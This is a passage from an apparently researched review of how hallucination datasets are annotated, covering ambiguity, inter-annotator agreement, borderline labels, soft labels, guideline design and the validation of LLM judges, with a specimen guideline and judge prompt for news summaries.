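Ambiguity was therefore more common than mislabelling. In one case, one text referred to "United" and another to the "Red Devils". Both are names for Manchester United, but someone who doesn't follow football might not know this. In other cases, the document gave only part of a person's name, or gave 1000.3 where the claim had 1000.

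A more detailed definition could settle some of these cases. Ambiguity about background knowledge accounted for 20% of the 159 claims, and ambiguity about numbers for another 10%. A dataset creator could decide in advance how much background knowledge annotators may use and how far a figure may be rounded. Vague wording (30%) and incomplete or indirect evidence in the document (38%) would be harder to cover with a rule.

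Ambiguous cases were also difficult to recognise. The two researchers' answers initially matched for only 52.4% of the claims. In 106 cases, they disagreed about whether the reasoning was correct, although neither had reported anything debatable. A second look showed that some of these disagreements were due to mistakes. Asking annotators whether a case is ambiguous is evidently not enough, because two people can both find it clear and reach opposite conclusions.

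As in the study by Nahum and colleagues, many of the wrong labels weren't missed errors. The number of claims labelled as supported rose from 872 to 897 after the review, even though the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones, so most corrections must have been from unsupported to supported. This could partly reflect which models were used to choose the cases for review. A model that accepts claims readily will mainly expose labels that are too strict, whereas one that looks for faults, as GPT-5 did in the medical study, will mainly expose errors that annotators missed.

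These proportions don't apply to the original datasets. Seo and colleagues had already used an LLM to remove about 42% of the claims as ambiguous or impossible to verify, and they didn't inspect claims where the models agreed with the dataset. They also saw the models' reasoning before deciding, so some of the labels they rejected may have been defensible.

### A study that would separate the explanations

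In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) identified mistakes using annotators' later judgments of their own work, not someone else's opinion. Four annotators decided whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking faithfulness, and explained each label in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the person who gave it no longer accepted any of their explanations for it.

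In one case, annotators compared the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5 with a text in which a newspaper's price for them "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece". One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected that explanation. Two others had pointed out that the text gave no maximum price.

Of the 500 items, 37.6% had at least one such error. Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels and 0.50 after the researchers removed explanations rejected by the annotators who wrote them. Items still had 1.5 different labels on average, so much of the disagreement wasn't due to mistakes that the annotators recognised. The researchers had chosen items with a history of disagreement, so these rates would probably be lower elsewhere. *EVADE* (2025) develops the method using explanations written by LLMs, which saves work but can't show whether the person who chose a label still stands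 by it.

Someone studying hallucination could combine this method with a change of definition.

1. Choose model outputs at random, including ones that nobody disputes, and add some with known errors. A review of disputed cases alone can't find errors that everyone missed.
2. Assign people and LLM judges at random to the faithfulness rule or the factual rule, with access to the same sources. Have them mark the words at fault and give a reason.
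3. At least a month later, show the labellers each disputed claim with the relevant evidence, but no verdict. They keep the same definition and label the claim again.
4. Show some of them a model's argument as well, and make some of the arguments wrong. The share of wrong arguments that people accept measures how easily the explanations sway them.
5. Finally, have everyone label the claims under the other definition.

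The three versions of the Forth Bridge summary should then give different results.

| Claim in the summary | Before seeing the evidence | After seeing the evidence | Cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge became a World Heritage Site in 2015 | The faithfulness group flags it and the factual group passes it | No change | Definition |
| The bridge opened in 1980 | Some people in both groups pass it | Nearly everyone flags it | Missed error |
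| The bridge will close "for repairs" | Both groups are split | Both groups are still split | Ambiguity |

Such a study would take a lot of work, since each of Weber-Genzel and colleagues' annotators spent about 41 hours on 500 short items, and long answers would take longer. Testing only Atasoy and colleagues' suggestion would take much less work. New reviewers could judge the same 141 summaries without seeing any labels or explanations, with half the reviewers using the faithfulness rule and half the factual rule. If the two groups made mostly the same decisions, differing definitions could not be the main reason for the conflicts.

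## Whether borderline cases should have labels of their own

Some cases stay debatable even when annotators read carefully and share a definition. One example is a summary that says "for repairs" when the news item is about repainting the Forth Bridge. The dataset's creator could make the rule precise enough that everyone has to answer yes or no, for example by stating that repainting isn't a repair. Or the creator could record that the case is borderline, either with a separate label or by publishing the annotators' votes.

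Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, makes the general case for recording differences between annotators. Plank calls plausible differences "human label variation" rather than "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right. Slips of attention are errors and don't count as variation. A single correct label makes sense for a question like "What is the capital of Italy?", but often doesn't for "Is this comment toxic?" Plank therefore wants dataset creators to publish each annotator's label, at least for part of the data, along with details such as how sure the annotator was.

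Some questions about hallucination have a definite answer, such as whether a news item gives 1890 as the opening year. Others are less clear, such as whether repainting is a repair. Even experts can disagree on questions like these, as medical experts did when they reviewed chatbot answers.

A yes-or-no rule is practical because a company must either show a customer an answer or withhold it. It can also prevent disagreements that don't come from ambiguity in the text. Annotators who apply different definitions will disagree about the World Heritage detail, even though each definition gives a clear answer. Publishing that disagreement as human variation would preserve a fault in the instructions. Plank concedes that separating errors from meaningful variation is an important unsolved problem. Disagreements caused by differing definitions are just as hard to separate from meaningful variation.

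### What a forced choice hides

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares asking annotators to choose one answer with asking them to mark every answer they consider reasonable. In this invented example, ten annotators decide whether each phrase is a hallucination.

| | World Heritage detail | "For repairs" |
|---|---|---|
| Only "yes" is reasonable | 5 | 0 |
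| Only "no" is reasonable | 5 | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 10 |
| Likely votes if they must choose one | 5 yes, 5 no | About 5 yes, 5 no |

The votes on the two details look the same, but the annotators disagree about the World Heritage detail and share a view of "for repairs". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal this difference, even if nobody makes a mistake. Adding a "maybe" option to a yes-or-no question solves the problem, provided annotators always choose it when both answers seem reasonable.

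In their simulations, one rating per item with a full set of options was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as three ratings per item without it. They also tested the idea on toxic comments, though not on hallucination labels, and found that the usual way of choosing a judge led to one that performed up to 34% worse than the best alternative. The comments came only with forced-choice ratings, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted more than one answer.

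### FaithBench's borderline labels

*FaithBench* gave annotators two borderline labels. Its 750 summaries came from ten models that each summarised the same 75 passages, and automatic detectors disagreed on most of them. The 11 annotators, most of them experts in detecting hallucinations, marked the doubtful words, labelled them and explained why.

A clear hallucination is "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it, so that a reader accepts or welcomes it. Something is "questionable" if it isn't clearly a hallucination and people may classify it differently. Any other hallucination is "unwanted". A summary's label is the worst one that an annotator gave to any part of it. From best to worst, the labels are consistent, benign, questionable and unwanted.

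| Labels compared | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

Bao and colleagues, who built the dataset, think the lower agreement figures show how subjective borderline cases are and justify giving them labels of their own. But vague labels would also lower agreement. Part of the drop is probably automatic too, since the first figure seems to leave out the borderline labels. Bao and colleagues list low agreement on these labels as a limitation and want better categories.

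To apply the definition of "questionable", annotators have to predict what other people would say. Someone who is sure that "for repairs" is acceptable, but expects colleagues to object, could reasonably choose either "consistent" or "questionable". To apply "benign", annotators have to guess what readers would welcome, and the label can overlap with "unwanted". In one of the paper's examples, a passage says that water has a smell and a model writes that water is odourless. World knowledge supports the model's claim, which suggests "benign", but contradicting the passage is one of the two kinds of "unwanted" hallucination.

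Despite these faults, the extra labels show how much a ranking depends on borderline cases. The table gives the share of each model's summaries that count as hallucinated, and the model's rank among the ten.

| | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Unwanted, questionable or benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% (1st) | 53% (joint 1st) | 67% (2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 53% (joint 1st) | 61% (1st) |
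| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (joint 3rd) | 61% (4th) | 83% (7th) |

The rates are high because the researchers chose difficult summaries. Claude falls to seventh in the last column because 21% of its summaries contained a benign hallucination and nothing worse. If the dataset had only two labels, readers would have just one of these columns and could not work out the others.

When Bao and colleagues tested detectors, they still had to reduce the four labels to two, so they counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as clean. They kept the original labels, so other researchers can reverse either choice.

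### What discussion changes

FaithBench's annotators first worked independently and then discussed their disagreements. Alpha was sometimes as low as 0 in the first round, and discussion raised it considerably. The researchers' explanation is that even experienced people can miss hallucinations. If so, the discussions mostly corrected oversights. An annotator might also have adopted a colleague's definition or given in. The instructions encouraged annotators to hold their ground if they were confident, which should have reduced the pressure to conform, but the agreement figures can't show why anyone changed a label.

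Bao and colleagues had annotators label the summaries in batches of 50, but they don't report agreement by batch. Those figures could have helped show whether discussion gave the annotators a shared definition or only led them to give way on particular summaries. If they had come to share a definition, people who kept working together should have agreed more often in the first round of each new batch. If they had only given way, each batch would have started with about as much disagreement as the last.

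In ordinary adjudication, a label counts as an error if the annotator later changes it to match the agreed one. Weber-Genzel and colleagues avoided this assumption by asking annotators to review the reasons for each label without requiring a consensus. They also found doubt about an item with unanimous labels, which a discussion limited to disputed labels would have missed. All four annotators had called the item a contradiction and given a reason. When they later judged these reasons, one annotator rejected their own, although the other three accepted it.

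### VeriGray's decision tree

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, agree that borderline cases need labels but consider FaithBench's too vague. Their dataset, VeriGray, uses FaithBench's documents and has 412 summaries and 2,044 sentences, including new summaries by more recent models such as GPT-5. Annotators label each sentence using a decision tree.

1. If the sentence states no fact, as in "Would you like to learn more?", label it *No-Fact*.
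2. If the document logically implies the sentence, label it *Explicitly-Supported* when the document contains an equivalent of everything in it, and *Implicitly-Supported* otherwise.
3. If the document contradicts the sentence, label it *Contradicting*.
4. In the remaining cases, search for outside evidence. If the document and outside knowledge together imply the sentence, label it *Out-Dependent*. If they don't, label it *Fabricated*.
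5. If the sentence or the document has several readings that lead to different labels, label the sentence *Ambiguous* and record each possible label.

Let *D* be the document, *E* knowledge of the outside world and *s* the sentence. The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies", and *E* ∪ *D* is everything in the document and outside knowledge combined. For a sentence with one reading that states a fact,

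$$\text{label}(s) = \begin{cases} \text{Supported} & \text{if } D \models s \\ \text{Contradicting} & \text{if } D \models \neg s \\ \text{Out-Dependent} & \text{if } D \not\models s \text{ and } E \cup D \models s \\ \text{Fabricated} & \text{if } D \not\models s,\ D \not\models \neg s \text{ and } E \cup D \not\models s \end{cases}$$

The "Supported" line combines the explicit and implicit labels.

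In the paper's main example, an article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus reports that he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and collected a sixth in 1986. A model's summary mentions six victories in the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so they may consider the summary's sentence fully supported. Other readers would have to look this up. Ding and colleagues label the sentence Out-Dependent, whether or not the annotator follows golf.

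The Ambiguous label covers a different problem. One article describes a plant planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. The plant caused a backlash in 2007, and the local government then moved it elsewhere. The summary states that the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The article supports this sentence if "in 2007" refers to the protests. But the article doesn't date the move, so the date is Fabricated if it refers to the relocation.

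*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where there is too little context to tell what a speaker meant, from vagueness, where a concept is poorly defined. "In 2007" is ambiguous because the writer could explain which event it refers to. "For repairs" is vague because knowing what the writer meant might not settle whether repainting counts as a repair. VeriGray has no separate label for vagueness, so an annotator would have to treat two senses of "repair" as two readings.

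### What the Out-Dependent label covers

VeriGray labels both the sentence about the Masters in the golf summary and the World Heritage detail in the Forth Bridge summary as Out-Dependent. The first uses outside knowledge to interpret something in the article, while the second adds new information. A company that wanted summaries to contain only what its documents report might accept the first and reject the second.

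Ding and colleagues group Out-Dependent and Ambiguous sentences under the heading "Not Sure", which is misleading for most of the group. A labeller can be certain both that the bridge is a World Heritage Site and that the news item doesn't mention it. The only open question is whether to judge the sentence by its faithfulness to the source or by its factual correctness. Across all the models, about 9% of sentences are Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% are Ambiguous, so a clear definition could settle most of VeriGray's borderline cases.

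The true share of ambiguous sentences may be higher, because people often fail to recognise ambiguity, as the study by Seo and colleagues found.

GPT-5's hallucination rate depends heavily on how a researcher counts Not Sure sentences. About 6% of its sentences are unfaithful, meaning Contradicting or Fabricated, and another 16% are Not Sure. The rate is about 6% if Not Sure sentences count as acceptable, about 22% if they count as hallucinations, and about 7% (6 in 84) if they are excluded.

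The gap is larger for whole summaries, which have about five sentences on average. Ding and colleagues found little sign that one unfaithful sentence makes the next more likely to be unfaithful, so a rough calculation can treat sentences as independent:

$$1 - 0.94^5 \approx 0.27 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.78^5 \approx 0.71$$

About 27% of five-sentence summaries would contain a hallucination under the lenient count, and about 71% under the strict one. The lenient count is close to what the factual rule would give, and the strict count to what the faithfulness rule would give.

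### Are VeriGray's labels more consistent?

Ding and colleagues criticise FaithBench, citing several sentences that they think its annotators labelled wrongly. One sentence credits the golfer Camilo Villegas with tying a record by scoring two holes-in-one. According to the article being summarised, the record was for the five holes-in-one that the players scored between them that day. Two of FaithBench's four annotators called the sentence questionable and one called it benign, though it misreports the article. As this example shows, annotators may use borderline labels for a plain error they haven't fully worked out.

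Another correction is less convincing. An article reports Turkey's claim that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the summary changes this to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all labelled the sentence unwanted, but Ding and colleagues relabel it Ambiguous because of the word "its". That word most naturally refers to Turkey, which would have had little reason to order a jet out of Syria. Whether a sentence counts as Ambiguous depends on how far-fetched a reading can be before an annotator should ignore it, which the formal definitions don't cover.

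The more serious weakness is that Ding and colleagues report no figure for agreement between annotators. Two graduate students who had published on trustworthy AI did the labelling, after training on examples and passing a quiz. They had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent sentence. These precautions are sensible, and the citations let other people check the labels. But the second annotator reviewed sentences that already had labels, so the procedure doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree. Bao and colleagues did measure agreement on FaithBench's borderline labels, though it was low. Ding and colleagues have written clearer definitions but haven't shown that people apply them more consistently.

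Their automatic check for mistakes also skipped sentences with borderline labels. Five LLMs checked the other sentences, and the annotators rechecked any label that a model disagreed with. This could catch an Out-Dependent sentence wrongly labelled Supported, but not the reverse.

The LLM judges that Ding and colleagues tested were poor at finding borderline sentences, and they usually mistook Out-Dependent sentences for supported ones. Giving GPT-5 the web pages that the annotators had collected made its Out-Dependent labels more precise but didn't help it find more of these sentences. A figure for human agreement would have helped to show whether the models are weak at this task or the categories are hard for anyone to apply. The instructions also differed, because annotators used Ambiguous only when different readings led to different labels, while the basic prompt told models to use it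 whenever a sentence or document had several interpretations.

Even the formal definitions don't settle where knowledge of language ends and knowledge of the world begins, so annotators have to decide. Ding and colleagues count knowledge of language as part of every document, and only knowledge of the world as external. But to a golf fan, "green jacket" may simply mean a Masters title, just as "the White House" can mean the US president's staff.

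The finer labels have a practical use. When GPT-5 was given the web pages, a user could have relied on its labels to accept over 60% of sentences, fewer than 4% of which were unfaithful, and sent the rest to a person to check.

### Keeping every annotator's vote

Dataset creators can also record disagreement without adding a label. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes Mu-SHROOM, a competition in which 43 teams tried to locate hallucinations in answers written in 14 languages. At least three annotators read each answer and highlighted whatever Wikipedia didn't support. If *k* of *n* annotators highlighted a character, its soft label is *k*/*n*, and its majority label is "hallucination" only if *k*/*n* is above 0.5. The table shows how this could work for the Forth Bridge summary with six annotators.

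| Words | Highlighted by | Soft label | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "opened in 1980" | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | Hallucination |
| "for repairs" | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | Hallucination |
| "became a World Heritage Site in 2015" | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | No hallucination |

A majority vote gives a debatable paraphrase the same label as a date that everyone rejected. The label also doesn't show that one more vote would have changed the result for the World Heritage detail.

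Vázquez and colleagues thought a single correct answer might be too simple, so they scored each system against both majority labels and soft labels, which reflect how many annotators highlighted each character. The winning system for Spanish scored 0.53 for overlap with the majority labels but 0.01 for correlation with the soft ones. It found many of the passages that most annotators had highlighted, but its probabilities were almost unrelated to how many had highlighted each character. It still won because the official ranking used the soft labels only to break ties.

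Soft labels don't show why annotators disagreed. Mu-SHROOM's guidelines define a hallucination as content that the provided Wikipedia page doesn't support, but they also encourage annotators to check other Wikipedia articles. If a true detail appears only in another article, an annotator who used just the provided page would highlight it, while one who checked the other article would accept it. A soft label of 0.5 could then result from annotators reading the guidelines in two ways. The votes also don't show which annotators found both answers reasonable, because annotators could write "UNSURE" only as a last resort.

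Agreement also varied by language. The overlap between annotators' highlights was 0.49 for English and 0.87 for Italian. Overlap falls as more people annotate, and some English answers had up to 12 annotators, but Vázquez and colleagues found that the number of annotators didn't explain the whole gap.

Some of the variation comes from the highlighting itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, returned to the 150 Chinese test answers and found odd highlights, such as ones covering only part of the word for "producer". They asked 40 new participants to correct the answers instead of highlighting them, with four people to each answer, and counted any text the participants deleted as a hallucination.

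| Annotators who had to agree | Tokens flagged by highlighting | Tokens flagged by rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 195 | 269 |
| 75% | 87 | 226 |
| 100% | 30 | 157 |

On average, requiring everyone to agree removed 85% of the highlighted tokens in an answer but only 42% of the rewritten ones. Average agreement per answer was 0.462 for highlighting and 0.756 for rewriting. The highlighting figure is surprisingly low, because two people marking tokens at random at the same rate would agree at least half the time. The two calculations may therefore not be fully comparable.

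The two groups also differed in more than their method. The rewriters could use Google or GPT-4o and had to make the answers factually accurate, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia and had to find what it didn't support. Unanimity is also easier to reach among four people than among six. Even so, all the rewriters removed a string of nonsense about percentages from one answer, and some of the original annotators had left parts of that string unmarked, so the soft labels there reflected missed errors rather than reasonable disagreement.

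## What written guidelines and detailed prompts can settle

Dataset creators who want annotators to agree can write more detailed rules. Schmidtová and colleagues found that existing definitions of hallucination differ on points such as what the text must agree with. They recommend that a definition settle these points and include concrete examples. Some people expect such rules to bring annotators and models into line, while others suspect that the rules raise agreement by narrowing the question until it is easy to answer. Several recent datasets combine explicit rules with high agreement, but in each case something besides the rules probably helped.

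### High agreement and what flatters it

The highest figures come from *Halluscoring 2026*, a competition to detect hallucinations in Arabic answers, whose two annotators reached kappas between 0.94 and 0.98. Their task was easier than most. The researchers had filtered the 827 questions for clarity, and each had a verified answer with supporting evidence. A wrong answer that expressed doubt counted as an ordinary error, so annotators didn't have to decide how misleading it was. The researchers had also chosen questions that consistently make models hallucinate, so rare labels were less likely to lower kappa.

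A good reference answer can settle even awkward cases. When asked what year the poet Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University, a model answered "1945". Qabbani did graduate in 1945, but from the University of Damascus. The answer is labelled a hallucination, presumably because it doesn't correct the question's false premise, which an annotator without the verified answer could easily have missed.

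In *Halluverse-M³*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two native speakers of each of four languages and gave them a written protocol with examples. Kappa was 0.83 for English, 0.79 for Arabic, 0.76 for Turkish and 0.74 for Hindi. A model had inserted a single error into each correct text, and the annotators saw the original and edited versions together. A change from "opened in 1890" to "opened in 1980" is easy to see side by side, so the task was closer to spotting a difference than to checking a summary against an article. *HalluVerse25* (2025), an earlier dataset of edited sentences, reports kappas between 0.72 and 0.81 after 45 minutes of training. Neither paper reports agreement among untrained annotators, so the figures don't show how much the training helped.

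Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* that deliberate errors are easier to agree on. They collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages, and had three people check each one. Some answers were random model outputs, some were outputs an LLM judge had preselected, and some came from people who had deliberately included a mistake. The same annotators worked on all three groups under the same guidelines.

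| Source of the answers | Agreement on whether an answer contains a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Random model outputs | 0.41 |
| Outputs preselected by a judge | 0.46 |
| Answers written by people | 0.57 |

The figures are a version of Krippendorff's alpha that is less sensitive to how common hallucinations are. Agreement on ordinary model outputs was only 0.41, even though the guidelines gave definitions, examples and decision rules, and the annotators had practised and attended a briefing. Annotators can still disagree when they are told which reference to judge against. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), annotators judged whether translations, paraphrases and definitions were supported by the intended meaning, and they were split on 29% to 32% of them.

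Agreement between people and LLM judges can also make the judges look more capable than they are. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave models programming requests that nobody could satisfy, such as using a software package that doesn't exist. Claude Opus 4.6 then labelled each response as a hallucination, a refusal or correct. It matched the human labels on 94% of 138 responses, with a kappa of 0.91. The judge had a note explaining why each request was impossible, so it didn't have to find out whether a package existed.

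The researchers labelled the 138 responses without seeing the judge's output, then re-examined every response on which they and the judge disagreed. The kappa of 0.91 measures agreement after that review, which could raise agreement but not lower it because it covered only the disagreements.

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success with questions about images. Three experts reached a kappa of 0.89 on 200 answers, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%. But about two-thirds of the questions in the full dataset needed only a yes or no, and the models hallucinated on about 11% of them. If the 200 answers were typical, a judge that never flagged a hallucination would have matched the experts on about 89%.

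Published figures may also overstate how often annotators agree. In their survey, Schmidtová and colleagues found 37 evaluations that gave an agreement figure, of which 20 reported high agreement, 15 medium and only 2 low. They suggest that some researchers with poor agreement chose not to report it.

### Finer categories

Researchers often ask annotators what kind of hallucination they found, and agreement usually falls as the categories become finer. In the second dataset used for *Halluscoring 2026*, agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type.

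The fall was much larger in the code benchmark. When Dasu and colleagues and their judge both found a hallucination, they also classified the model's behaviour into one of four categories: inventing something confidently, giving a warning and then writing the code anyway, quietly solving a different problem, or producing something unusable. They chose the same category for 67% of 42 responses. This is poor agreement, because confident invention accounted for about two-thirds of all hallucinations in the study. If both labellers used the categories about as often as they occurred overall, they would agree 49% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.35.

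However, the judge was much more consistent on another fine distinction. Dasu and colleagues also classified hallucinations by the first stage at which ordinary software tools would catch them. Some code doesn't parse, some calls a package that doesn't exist, and some runs but comes with a false description. A human labeller and the judge agreed on 29 of 30 responses, with a kappa of 0.95. The sample is small, but the difference may be because a programmer can test whether code parses or a package exists, whereas deciding whether a passing remark amounts to a warning takes judgement.

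Mickus and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words at fault and assign each highlight to a type. The overlap between two people's highlights is the amount of text both highlighted, divided by the amount that either did. For the 9,200 answers that a judge had preselected, it averaged 0.42 if the types could differ and 0.31 if they had to match. These figures aren't corrected for chance, so they aren't comparable with kappas. Requiring a match can only lower the overlap, but the size of the drop shows that people often marked the same words and chose different types.

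Annotators most often confused "invention" with "mischaracterization". Under the guidelines, something mentioned in the answer is an invention if it isn't in the image, and a mischaracterization if it is there but misidentified. The guidelines give calling a van a "bus" as an example of mischaracterization, and "red bus" when no bus is visible as an example of invention. If the image shows a van and the answer mentions a bus, both rules could apply, because there is no bus in the image but the model may have mistaken the van for one. The annotator then has to guess what the model was describing.

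This confusion wouldn't affect a hallucination rate, since both types count as hallucinations, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to know whether a model was inventing objects or misrecognising them.

### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Kappa measures only the reliability of labels, which is whether different people, or the same person on different days, would give the same ones. It does not measure validity, which is whether the labels record what they are meant to. If a guideline defined a hallucination as any summary longer than 30 words, annotators would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be useless for identifying hallucinations.

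*Halluscoring 2026* and the code benchmark by Dasu and colleagues show that two reliable rules can conflict. Both studies report kappas above 0.9. Suppose a model warns that a package may not exist and then explains how to install it. Dasu and colleagues count this as a hallucination, but under the *Halluscoring 2026* rule, the warning would make it an ordinary error. Warnings followed by code made up 19% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues found, so excluding them would lower the hallucination rate on impossible requests from 54% to about 44%. The kappas don't help to choose between the rules, because the choice depends on whether a warning is enough to protect the programmer, who may install the package anyway.

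Social scientists have long had to measure contested ideas such as ideology. In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow these social science methods. The paper adapts a framework from political science that separates four levels, shown here for news summaries.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by "hallucination" |
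| Systematized concept | A claim in a summary that the news article doesn't support |
| Measurement instruments | The guideline, the annotators or judge prompt, and the voting rule |
| Measurements | The label on each summary, and the hallucination rate |

Moving from the first level to the second requires choosing one meaning over others, and moving from the second to the third requires a way to detect what that definition describes. People can disagree about either step. Better training for annotators may help with detection, but it can't settle which definition to use, because someone has to choose one.

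Wallach and colleagues want the definition settled separately so that people who don't build AI systems can take part. A doctor who relies on summaries may have no opinion on a judge prompt but a strong one on whether a summary can include anything that isn't in the patient's record. Wallach and colleagues also describe several ways to test validity. The simplest is to ask whether the definition and the resulting labels look reasonable. Another is to check whether the labels predict something they should. For example, a researcher could test whether people who read flagged summaries form more false beliefs about the article than people who read unflagged ones.

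### A specimen guideline

Wallach and colleagues recommend that guidelines define the concept and each thing annotators should look for, with examples and counterexamples. They also recommend that researchers train the annotators and run a pilot. The guideline below is for summaries of news items. Annotators use it to check whether a summary is faithful to the item, on the assumption that readers will use the summary as a record of what the item contains.

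1. *Reference.* Check the summary only against the news item, even if you think the item is wrong.
2. *Support.* The item supports a claim if it states the claim in any wording, or if the claim has to be true when everything in the item is true.
3. *Background knowledge.* You may use the meanings of words, arithmetic and knowledge of which country a place is in. Don't use any other outside fact to support a claim.
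4. *Hedged claims.* Treat words such as "may" and "possibly" as part of the claim. "Possibly X" needs an item that presents X as possible. "May happen" is unsupported if the item says that it will happen.
5. *Unsupported but true.* Label the claim unsupported. Then look it up and record separately whether it is true, false or impossible to establish.
6. *Unit.* Label one sentence at a time as "supported" or "unsupported". One unsupported claim makes the sentence unsupported. Copy out the shortest words at fault. If both labels seem reasonable after a second reading, answer "either".
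7. *Votes.* Three people label every sentence separately. A sentence is supported or unsupported if at least two of them choose that label, and otherwise it is unresolved. A summary contains a hallucination if at least one sentence is unsupported. Publish every vote, and report the number of unresolved sentences beside the hallucination rate.

These rules cover much of the checklist that Liu and colleagues propose for their general definition. They use the sentence as the unit partly because people agree less about exact words, as Niu and colleagues found. Recording truth separately lets another researcher recalculate the results for factual correctness without new annotators, except where the news item itself is wrong.

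The table shows how the guideline applies to three sentences about the news item on the Forth Bridge. According to the item, the railway bridge near Edinburgh opened in 1890 and will close to trains this weekend for repainting.

| Sentence in the summary | Reasoning | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge became a World Heritage Site in 2015." | The item doesn't mention this, though it is true | Unsupported, with "true" recorded separately |
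| "The Scottish bridge will close this weekend and possibly on Monday." | Rule 3 allows "Scottish", but nothing in the item suggests that the closure could continue into Monday | Unsupported |
| "Rail passengers face disruption this weekend." | The item reports a closure but doesn't mention passengers | Left open |

Annotators who disagreed about the first sentence because of their definitions should now agree. The hedge in the second sentence no longer gives them a reason to disagree. Two annotators who both apply rule 2 carefully could still disagree about the third. One might think that closing a railway bridge disrupts passengers by definition, while the other might think disruption is only likely, since the operator could have arranged another route.

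The dataset creator could add "disruption" to the examples, but the next summary might mention "inconvenience" or "travel misery". A stricter rule could ban every inference, but annotators would then have to reject even harmless ones, like the bridge being more than a century old. The current guideline lets annotators say that they find both labels reasonable, which leaves the sentence unresolved.

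### The same rules as a judge prompt

An LLM judge should receive the same rules as the annotators, preferably in the same words. Mickus and colleagues say their judge's instructions closely match the human guidelines, but the two differ on an important point. Annotators had to mark anything the image didn't support, including the claim that an ordinary tropical beach is in Thailand, while the judge's prompt describes hallucinations as statements that contradict the image. A picture of an unidentified beach doesn't contradict the claim that the beach is in Thailand, so a judge could follow its instructions and still pass the claim.

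Even the paper and the guidelines differ about hedges. According to the paper, annotators should not mark expressions of uncertainty as hallucinations, but under the guidelines they should ignore only the hedge and still check the claim behind it. An annotator who had read only the paper might accept "it looks like the man is a teacher", while one who followed the guidelines might highlight "teacher".

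A prompt that matches the specimen guideline could read as follows. The words in square brackets mark where the texts go.

> Read the news item and the summary. Then label the target sentence, which comes from the summary.
>
> Choose "supported" if the news item supports every claim in the sentence. Choose "unsupported" if there is at least one claim that it does not support. Choose "either" only if both labels still seem reasonable after a second reading.
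>
> The item supports a claim if it states the claim in any wording, or if the claim has to be true when everything in the item is true. Check the sentence only against the item, even if you think the item is wrong.
>
> You may use the meanings of words, arithmetic and knowledge of which country a place is in. Do not use any other outside fact to support a claim. A claim that goes beyond the item is unsupported even if you know that it is true.
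>
> Treat words such as "may" and "possibly" as part of the claim. "Possibly X" needs an item that presents X as possible. "May happen" is unsupported if the item says that it will happen.
>
> Copy out the shortest words at fault, or write "none". Explain your decision in one sentence, then give the label.
>
> News item: [news item]
> Summary: [summary]
> Target sentence: [sentence]

The prompt leaves out rule 5's question about truth because asking it might encourage the judge to use outside knowledge. A judge with access to a search engine could then use a second prompt to check whether the unsupported claims are true.

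### Checking the judge against people

Before using the judge, the dataset creator should compare its labels with those of people who followed the same guideline and hadn't seen its output. A set of 300 sentences might be enough, with 100 for improving the prompt and 200 for a final test.

About half of the test sentences should be unsupported, because a judge's detection rate is very uncertain when it is measured on only a few. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, the better judge caught 6 of the 8 readouts that people had not accepted, so its true detection rate could plausibly be from about 35% to 97%. If a judge caught 80 of 100 unsupported sentences, the range would be about 71% to 87%.

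A balanced test set makes kappa more informative but doesn't show how the judge will perform when hallucinations are rare. Suppose the judge catches 80 of the 100 unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 10 of the 100 supported ones. Its kappa is 0.70, which many researchers would accept. If only 5% of sentences in ordinary summaries are unsupported, the share it flags will be

$$0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.135$$

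The judge would report a rate of 13.5% when the true rate is 5%, and most of its flags would be false alarms. The creator should therefore publish both error rates as well as kappa.

A judge prompt has to be tested on different outputs from those used to improve it. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn structured data into sentences and had LLM judges score the results for faithfulness from 1 to 5. They revised the judge prompt by running it on DeepSeek V4 Pro with 540 outputs they had scored themselves, then tested it on 108 others. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.56 to 0.35. With the same prompt, Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both sets. A dataset creator who had tested only DeepSeek, and only on the first set, would have trusted it far too much.

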